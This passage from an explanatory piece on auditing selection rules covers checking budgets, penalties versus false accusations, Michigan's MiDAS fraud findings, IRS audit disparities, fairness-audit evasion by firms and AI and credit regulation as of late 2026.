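The model assumes that applicants know how often the lender checks and that a large lie is no easier to detect than a small one. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that if large lies are easier to detect, people may do better by telling small lies about several features.

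### Where should a limited budget go?

Earlier models are mostly about which people to check. Estornell and colleagues consider an agency that can make a fixed number of checks and fines anyone it catches lying. When everyone above a cutoff gets the benefit, the agency should be equally likely to check every accepted applicant who might have lied to get in. If it checked some lies less often, people would tell those lies instead. It can skip anyone whose other records show that they qualify. If the fine equals the value of the benefit, lying stops being worthwhile once the agency checks half of those who might have lied. If the fine is three times the value, a quarter is enough.

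The problem is harder when places are limited, because the value of a lie then depends on what everyone else reports. Finding the best checking policy is NP-hard, but checking successful applicants at random can come close. With 100 places, 40 checks and a fine equal to the value of a place, the largest possible gain from lying under random checking exceeds that under the best policy by at most 0.2 times the value of a place.

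In 2023, Estornell, Chen and colleagues, in *Incentivizing Recourse through Auditing in Strategic Classification*, added the option for applicants to actually improve instead of lying. They found that checking all accepted applicants at the same rate is best both for a lender that cares only about its own returns and for an agency that wants as many people as possible to prefer improving to lying. Checks deter faking by increasing the expected loss from it. Under some conditions, even the self-interested lender should spend part of its checking budget on subsidies for people who improve, because subsidies reduce the gain from faking.

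In both papers, the scoring rule is fixed and the checks target people rather than features. When a lender can check each feature at a different rate, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that it should use its next check where it will deter the most valuable group of fakers, which may not be on the feature that people fake most. Suppose the penalty for getting caught is 2, so each percentage point added to the chance of detection raises the gain needed to make faking worthwhile by 0.02. Sixty people would fake their income, with gains spread evenly from 0 to 0.4, and 100 others would fake their assets, with gains spread evenly from 0 to 1. Each point then deters three people if it goes to income and two if it goes to assets. A lender with 30 points should put 20 into income and 10 into assets, which deters 80 people, compared with 60 if all 30 went into assets.

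People also differ in how much they lose when caught. If two people would each gain 0.4 by faking, a detection rate of 20% deters the one who would lose 2 if caught, but deterring the one who would lose only 1 takes a rate of 40%. The checking needed to deter people with the least to lose may not be worth the expense, so some faking can remain under the best policy.

The income and assets example is simple because each person has only one feature to fake. The applicant who was a point short had two. If the lender checks only her assets, she fakes her income, so the lender has to check both to deter her. With many features, and applicants who can each fake a different pair, the lender has to choose which combinations to check. This is like finding the ten guests at a large party with the most friendships among them, which is also NP-hard. Each guest is a feature, and each friendship is an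 applicant whom the lender deters only by checking both features.

The difficulty comes from combining overlapping features with a fixed limit on checks. A computer can find the exact best plan when there are only a few features. It can also do so efficiently with many features if the lender can buy unlimited checks at a fixed price each, provided the lender aims to deter faking and gives itself no credit for catching people who fake anyway.

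Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, more cautiously assume that applicants settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the agency. One of their examples is Supplemental Security Income, an American program that pays monthly cash to people with less than $2,000 in countable assets. They give a fast method for finding a nearly optimal set of checking rates. Under their assumptions, an agency that adjusts its rates after seeing the claims does no better than one that fixes them in advance. They also prove that larger penalties never reduce the agency's payoff or social welfare, but in their model only people who misreport are penalized.

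### What if the checks make mistakes?

Suppose that, for the lender that asks about savings, a false answer still costs the applicant 0.2 and getting caught costs 2. The gain from faking is 0.8, so the lender must catch 40% of liars to deter it. Suppose also that the checks flag honest people at a tenth of the rate at which they catch liars.

| Detection rate | Unqualified people accepted, per 100 applicants | Honest people wrongly flagged, per 100 applicants |
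|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 20% | 40 | 1 |
| 40% | 0 | 2 |
| 80% | 0 | 4 |

Above 40%, nobody is left to deter, so everyone the lender flags is innocent and further checking only flags more honest people. A severe enough penalty may also stop honest people from applying. If the loss were 20 instead of 2, they would stop applying once the detection rate passed 50%.

The lender can also deter faking with fewer checks and a larger penalty, because applicants respond only to the chance of detection multiplied by the loss. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti compare the mix a firm would choose with the choice of a social planner, who also counts the harm to wrongly accused people. Suppose that checking costs the lender 5 per 100 applicants at a detection rate of 100%, and proportionally less at lower rates, and that each wrongful rejection costs it 1. Let the harm to a wrongly flagged person be half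 the square of their loss, so doubling the loss quadruples the harm. Each row of this table shows a mix that deters all faking.

| Detection rate | Loss when caught | Lender's costs, per 100 applicants | Harm to honest people, per 100 applicants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| 40% | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 20% | 4 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 10% | 8 | 1 | 16 | 17 |

A lender that ignores the harm chooses the largest penalty the law allows and checks as little as possible. The planner chooses a penalty of 2 and a detection rate of 40%. If faking became more profitable, the planner would check more often and keep the penalty the same.

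This disagreement depends on harm growing faster than the penalty. If harm were proportional to the penalty, a rule with fewer but larger penalties would do the same total harm to honest people, and the planner would agree with the lender. Faster growth is plausible, since a family that could manage a $1,000 penalty might lose its home over a $10,000 one.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

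Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud. MiDAS searched claimants' records for discrepancies, sent out questionnaires and issued findings. It then started collecting the money, sometimes by intercepting tax refunds or taking part of people's wages, according to a federal court's ruling in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020). Failing to return the questionnaire or choosing certain multiple-choice answers led to a finding of fraud, according to the Sixth Circuit's appeal ruling in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

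The state later reviewed 62,784 fraud penalties that people hadn't appealed. The results are in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The computer had decided 40,195 of the cases alone, and the agency reversed 85% of those findings. In the other 22,589, the computer had referred the case to an investigator, and the agency reversed 44%. Together that is about 44,000 reversals, or 70%. (The often-quoted figure of 93%, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported, comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases.)

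Human involvement therefore didn't prevent a high error rate. It may have reduced errors, but the investigators may also have received different kinds of cases. The percentages also don't measure how often MiDAS flagged honest claimants, because that depends on how many it didn't flag.

In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to commit fraud. The models treat any difference between a report and the truth as a lie, so they leave out honest mistakes. Someone who makes an honest mistake can't respond to the threat of a penalty by deciding to be honest.

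Penalizing honest people also weakens deterrence because people have less reason to comply when complying does little to improve their chances, as in Penn and Patty's model.

In August 2015 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency began requiring trained staff to review every potential fraud case, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases* (2017). By August 2017 it was refunding more than $20.8 million. The State of Michigan (2022) announced a further $20 million settlement with people who had sued, three months after the state's supreme court ruled that they could seek damages. Lawsuits like this make an agency bear some of the harm that the firm in the model ignores, though in this case that took seven years.

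Weak checks are expensive too. The same agency paid more than $245 million on ineligible claims between January 2020 and October 2022, according to a state audit described in Michigan Public's *Final UIA audit finds ineligible payments, undercalculated penalties* (2023). That period included the pandemic, so the figure doesn't show that ending automated findings caused the losses.

### Who gets checked?

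Even accurate checks can fall unevenly on different groups. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied about 148 million American tax returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for tax year 2014. It estimated that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, a gap of 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points when the overall audit rate was 0.54%. Results were similar for other years between 2010 and 2018.

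The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighborhoods. They give a range because such estimates contain errors, and they checked their assumptions against some taxpayers who had reported their race elsewhere.

The IRS heavily audits people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-income workers, and Black taxpayers claim it more often. This doesn't fully explain the disparity in audit rates, because among people who claimed the credit, the IRS still audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others. The IRS also audited Black claimants more often than other claimants who had underreported similar amounts of tax.

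Elzayn and colleagues traced much of this gap to the IRS's main program for auditing these claimants, which targeted people who claimed too much in credits rather than people who underpaid the most tax overall. The largest underpayments came from people who hid business income, who were disproportionately not Black. Only part of what they owed showed up as excess credits, so the program gave them low priority. Returns from Black claimants more often appeared to break the rules on who can claim a child, and the program did target those errors.

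The researchers used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers to simulate other ways of selecting returns to audit. When they selected claimants by total underpaid tax, Black claimants would have been audited at a lower rate than other claimants. In the terms of Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, the IRS had decided which kinds of misreporting were most valuable to deter, and that decision affected who was audited.

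Audits can be a heavy burden even for people who have done nothing wrong. The IRS typically freezes a low-income taxpayer's refund during an audit and generally disallows the claim if the taxpayer doesn't reply in time. About 70% of audits happen by mail, and these account for most of the racial gap, according to SIEPR's *IRS disproportionately audits Black taxpayers*, a summary from a Stanford research institute. Mail audits cost the IRS much less than in-person audits. In the simulations, targeting total underpaid tax uncovered more of it with the same number of audits, but each audit cost more because checking business income takes more work than asking for proof that a child lives at home.

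## What can a regulator require of a selection rule, and can it check compliance?

A regulator that audits a lender has much the same problem as a lender that checks its applicants. The lender knows more about its rule than the regulator does, and it can adjust the rule to pass an audit without serving the law's purpose. The law might ban certain features, require similar results for different groups, or set conditions on what the rule encourages people to do. Applicants and firms can respond to each of these requirements in ways that defeat it.

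### Bans on features

Applicants can put banned information back into the record without meaning to. Suppose the law forbids colleges from considering home background. If only applicants from well-off homes can afford a course that raises their test scores, as in an earlier example, the scores indicate who comes from such a home. A college that uses the scores then obeys the ban but still selects by home background.

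A firm can also break a ban in a way that an audit misses. Take a university that may admit different shares of applicants to different departments, but may not favor either of two groups within a department. An auditor could compare the groups in every department, but it is easier to average the differences over all of them. Yang, Xiao and Mazaheri (2026), in *Masking Causality and Conditional Dependence*, give an example in which a university passes the average check while treating the groups very differently. With 300 applicants, it looks like this:

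| Department | Group | Applicants | Share who would graduate | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| First | B | 180 | 50% | 0 |
| Second | A | 80 | 25% | 0 |
| Second | B | 20 | 100% | 20 |

Group B's admission rate is 50 percentage points lower than group A's in the first department and 100 points higher in the second. The first department has twice as many applicants, so the average difference, weighted by applicants, is zero. Of the 30 students admitted, 25 graduate. If the university treated the groups alike within each department, at most 15 of 30 admitted students would graduate.

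The university doesn't have to intend this. Yang and colleagues prove that a program that maximizes graduations, limited only by the average check, will almost always treat the groups differently within departments. They also simulated parole decisions using data on American defendants. Even when the auditor checked both the average and each category of case, a rule that used minority status covertly took more than twice as long to detect as one that used it openly. The difference grew with the number of categories, because each one then had fewer cases to test.

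Yang and colleagues conclude that regulators need to control the decision rule, not just audit its decisions. Controlling the rule would expose this university, but it wouldn't help with the college's test score, because the college's rule really doesn't use home background.

### Parity of results

A requirement of equal results would catch the college, but results change when people respond to a selection rule. A rule that narrows the gap between groups on old data can widen it once applicants adapt. A firm can also make its figures look fair by discouraging applications from people it would have treated badly.

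A firm can also meet a parity requirement without treating people fairly. Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants, half of them qualified. A lender accepts the best 40 from the first group and draws 40 from the second by lottery. The acceptance rates are equal, but 40 of the 50 qualified people in the first group get loans, compared with about 20 of the 50 in the second. People in the second group also can't improve their chances by becoming better borrowers.

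Requiring equal error rates would rule this out, but to check compliance the regulator has to know which rejected applicants were qualified, and the lender never finds out whether they would have repaid.

### Conditions on incentives

Vo and colleagues propose two protections for applicants. Under the first, people's responses to a rule must not lower the outcomes of those it selects. If *θ* is the list of weights the college announces, *θ*\* the list of causal weights, and the matrix *E* shows how effort moves each feature, the condition is

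*θ*′*EE*′*θ*\* > 0.

The left side is proportional to how much applicants' responses raise their actual college grades. This amount can be negative when working on one feature takes time away from another. Suppose each unit of weight on the test raises test scores by 1 and lowers high-school grades by 0.5, and each unit of weight on high-school grades raises those grades by 1 and lowers test scores by 0.5. As before, only high-school grades affect college grades, with a causal weight of 0.5.

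| Weight on test | Weight on high-school grades | Change in high-school grades | Change in college grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | +0.5 | +0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.1 |

A rule passes here if it gives high-school grades more than half the weight it gives the test. This requirement is weak, because even a rule that leads to almost no improvement passes.

The second protection limits how much of their admission chance applicants lose because the college uses the weights that suit it best instead of the causal weights. Vo and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the share of applicants who lose more than *M* is at most

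Φ(−(*M*/*L* + *λ*) ÷ *σd*).

Here Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value, and *d* is the distance between the two sets of weights. *L* is the most that one extra point of predicted grade can add to someone's chance of admission, and *σ* is the spread of applicants' starting features. *λ* is how much more the college's weights raise predicted grades through effort than the causal weights would.

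In an earlier example, the causal weights were 0.4 and 0.9, and the weights that produced the most improvement were 0.87 and 0.49. The distance between these two pairs of weights is 0.62. If *L* is 0.5, *σ* is 1 and *λ* is 0.18, at most 27% of applicants lose more than 10 percentage points of their admission chance. If applicants responded five times as strongly, *λ* would be 0.91 and at most 4% would lose that much.

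The limit falls because everyone's predicted grades rise, and the proof assumes that a given prediction always brings the same chance of admission. A college with a fixed number of places would have to raise its standard, so applicants would have less protection than the formula implies.

The proof also assumes that the weights that best encourage improvement are a good guide to whom the college should pick. This assumption fails for the college that gave a useless test a large weight because high scores were a sign of a comfortable home, so the guarantee doesn't cover the case where it is most needed. When several colleges compete, the guarantee also requires the colleges that applicants want to attend to reward sufficiently similar things.

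### What the records can't show

To meet the first condition, a college has to know how effort changes features and how features affect outcomes. To check the assumptions behind the second, the regulator has to know the causal weights. Confounding and selection bias hide this information from both the college and the regulator. In an earlier example, college grades rose with test scores even though the test had no effect on grades, so a regulator that trusted the records would approve a rule based only on the test.

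The college in that case has little reason to run the experiments that would reveal the causal weights, though it isn't hiding anything. A regulator would probably have to order those experiments.

A college that does have better data might show the regulator only part of it. Rosenthal (2026), in *Identification Design*, gives an example of how true but selective figures can mislead a policymaker. It concerns a choice between treatments, but it also fits a college that wants a regulator to believe that a preparatory course helps students:

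| Home background | Succeeded without the course | Succeeded with the course |
|---|---|---|
| Less comfortable | 0 of 40 | 0 of 10 |
| Comfortable | 5 of 10 | 10 of 40 |
| Total | 5 of 50 | 10 of 50 |

The course halves the success rate of students from comfortable homes and has no effect on the others. (This assumes that students who took the course were otherwise no different from those of the same background who didn't.) Of these 100 students, 25 would succeed if nobody took the course, and between 12 and 13 would if everyone did. But if the college reports only the totals, the course appears to double the success rate.

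Assuming the worst about everything it can't see doesn't protect the regulator. It can then count on only 5 successes in 100 without the course and 10 with it, so it still prefers the course. Rosenthal proves that in such settings, someone who controls what a policymaker this cautious sees can lead it to choose any of the treatments while withholding very little, even if the policymaker knows that person's motives.

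The natural remedy is to make firms commit in advance to what they will report. American law does this for many medical trials. Within 21 days of enrolling the first patient, researchers must register the trial and the outcomes they will measure.

### Can incentives replace inspection?

A regulator that can't inspect a firm's model could try to make the market unprofitable for firms that break the rules. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, study when this is possible. In their model, a firm pays a fee to enter the market and picks a license from a menu. Each license sets how much the firm can earn based on how its model performs on test cases. The firm knows how good its model is, but the regulator sees only the test results.

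The menu works if every compliant firm can find a license from which it expects to earn more than the fee, and no non-compliant firm can. Singh and colleagues prove that such a menu exists only if every mixture of non-compliant behaviors is also non-compliant. This requirement is sufficient if a technical condition about borderline cases also holds.

Suppose the law requires a lender's model to classify more than 70% of applicants correctly in each of two groups. One model is right for 90% of the first group and 60% of the second, and another is right for 60% and 90%, so both break the law. But a lender that flips a coin for each applicant to decide which model to use averages 75% in both groups, which complies with the law.

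Under any license, the coin-flipping lender expects to earn the average of what the two models would earn separately. If the fee is 15 and neither model can earn more than that, the coin flip can't either, so a compliant lender stays out of the market. If the regulator offers a license under which the coin flip earns 16, at least one of the two models also earns 16 or more, so a non-compliant lender enters.

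A floor for one group alone doesn't have this problem, because mixing two models that each score 70% or less for that group can't produce a score above 70%. The problem comes from combining the two floors. Singh and colleagues point out that it can arise with any checklist of requirements, even if each requirement would be enforceable separately.

The regulator could respond by treating every mixture of non-compliant models as non-compliant, but this would be very strict. The law requires a score of more than 70% for each group, so a model that scored 100% for one group and 70% for the other would break it, as would a model with those scores reversed. Choosing between the two models by coin flip would average 85% for each group, and this mixture would also count as non-compliant. A lender that served both groups equally well would therefore need to score more than 85% for each.

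The regulator could also choose a requirement that mixtures can't defeat, such as a floor on average accuracy. If the groups are the same size, both of the original models average 75%, so both would pass a 70% floor. If the second group were given three-quarters of the weight, the model that serves it badly would score 67.5% and fail, but the model that serves the first group badly would score 82.5% and pass.

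Uncertain evidence can keep out compliant firms too. In one simulation by Singh and colleagues, the law allowed a gap of up to 60 percentage points between two groups' approval rates. The licenses were based on an imperfect measure of the gap, and firms with a true gap of 50 points stayed out even though they complied. Firms entered only when the gap was about 45 points or less. The model assumes that firms calculate their expected earnings correctly and don't coordinate with one another.

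### Is the coin flip evasion?

For applicants in the second group, the coin flip raises the chance of a correct decision from 60% under the first model to 75%. Singh and colleagues describe mixing as a way for a firm to get around the law without improving its models. But a single model that was 75% accurate for both groups would give these applicants the same chance, and nobody would call using it evasion.

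How often the lender flips the coin matters. If it flips once and uses the same model all year, one group gets 60% accuracy throughout. The odds at the start of the year are the same as before, but one group is certain to get lower accuracy than the law requires.

A regulator can tell these cases apart by judging a large batch of decisions as a whole. When a license pays case by case, earnings average out as the theorem requires. Suppose instead that the regulator grades 1,000 decisions for each group and approves the lender only if both scores are above 70%. A lender that flips a coin for each applicant to choose between the two models will almost always pass, while one that uses a single model or flips only once a year will almost always fail.

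Even with batches, a model that falls just short of the legal requirement can pass by luck. One that scores 90% for the first group and 69% for the second would do so nearly a quarter of the time. If applying costs 15 and approval is worth 100, a lender gains on average by applying whenever its chance of passing is above 15%, so a lender with this model would apply. The regulator could demand a higher score in the audit than the law requires, but it would then reject some lenders that comply.

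The coin flip is open to other objections. A lender that knew which group each applicant belonged to could use the better model for each group and score 90% for both, unless the law forbade using group membership. Two identical applicants may also get different decisions, as with any lottery. But a ban on random choice would be hard to enforce, since the lender could choose the model by the last digit of the application number.

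On balance, a lender that flips a coin for each applicant has complied with the requirement as written. If the regulator wants every model in use to meet the floor, it should say so, and it will need access to the models to check.

### Firms that learn where the line is

A precise requirement is easier to audit, but it also lets firms see exactly how little they have to do. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulates markets of 80 firms that learn from experience which strategies pay, from going well beyond the law to openly breaking it. When the rule was precise enough for a computer to apply, 41% of firms ended up just inside the legal limit, compared with 37% under a vaguer rule. An index of consumer harm was also higher under the precise rule, at 0.202 compared with 0.175.

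The regulator's own measurements exaggerated the change. The measured share of firms near the limit rose from 28% to 40%, partly because a precise rule also makes it easier to measure how close firms are to the limit. A real regulator that saw this increase could easily conclude that it was entirely due to firms behaving worse.

Regularly updating the rule lowered harm only to 0.194 and didn't reliably move firms away from the limit. A better design kept the expected number of audits the same, but randomized part of the auditing and intervened when there were signs of actual harm. Harm fell to 0.177, about the same as under the vague rule, and most of the benefit came from the interventions. However, 80% of firms still used strategies close to or over the limit.

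The simulation assumes a cost and a level of harm for each strategy, and that firms copy profitable strategies more often when rules are precise, so its numbers don't estimate how real firms behave. It shows that these assumptions are enough to produce bunching at a legal limit, which is a good reason to look for bunching in real compliance data.

### What the law requires in late 2026

Under the July 2026 amendment to the EU AI Act, the duties on developers and users of high-risk systems for hiring, education and credit now start on 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For high-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the duties start in August 2028.

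The same amendment gives organizations a wider legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A firm needs such data to check whether it meets any parity requirement, because it can't compare groups' results without knowing which group people belong to.

In the United States, Colorado has moved away from regulating results. Its 2024 AI law would have required users of AI systems to take steps against discrimination (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Businesses had criticized the law's requirements for impact assessments and risk management. In May 2026 the state replaced it with a law consisting mainly of notice and documentation requirements and consumer rights. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower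 Statute*, 2026).

Colorado was still drafting the detailed rules in October. Its attorney general's office said it would focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adjusted. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that such a statement neither binds the state nor defines those violations.

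California's rules on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), they cover only systems that make significant decisions without real human involvement, while Colorado's rules cover any system whose output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects its outcome. Both sets of rules cover lending, housing, education, jobs and health care, and Colorado's also cover insurance and public benefits.

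California requires businesses to let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a human who can overturn it. Tools that only assess how well someone would perform in a job or course are exempt if they work for that purpose and don't unlawfully discriminate. A hiring test might qualify when it is new but no longer qualify once applicants have learned to game it.

Federal credit regulation has also moved away from judging results. Regulation B, the main regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had included an "effects test" since 1977. Under this test, a lending practice could be discriminatory because of its results, even if the lender didn't intend them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the test in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. It is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading of the Act, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final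 Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*.

The change follows an April 2025 executive order that told agencies to drop this kind of liability from their guidance, regulation and enforcement, as NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* explains. In hiring, the Civil Rights Act itself forbids unjustified practices that disproportionately exclude people by race or sex, so applicants can still sue over a practice's results.

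### Does any law require testing after people have responded?

Most of the duties in Colorado and California concern individual decisions. An applicant may learn that a lender used an automated system, correct a mistake in her data or appeal, but none of this shows how a selection rule has changed applicants' behavior as a whole.

Some regulations require fresh data. Regulation B has long required lenders whose scoring systems use an applicant's age to revalidate those systems periodically, so that they still predict who will repay. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to have had them independently audited for bias within the past year. The audits normally use records of people who applied while the tool was in use, so they reflect any ways applicants responded to it, but the law doesn't define a failing result.

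In the EU, such testing is most likely to come through post-market monitoring, which tracks how a system performs once it is in use. The European Commission has to publish guidance on this monitoring, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The Commission could use the guidance to ask firms to look for changes in applicants' behavior, for example by checking for bunching at a cutoff.

A regulator can use fresh data to check whether a rule still predicts well and how different groups fare under it, but not whether the rule encourages improvement. The college that refitted its formula after every applicant took the test course would have passed a revalidation, even though the course had not improved anyone's college grades. A regulator could discover this only by making the college vary its weights and track what happened to its students, and none of these laws clearly requires a college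 to do so.
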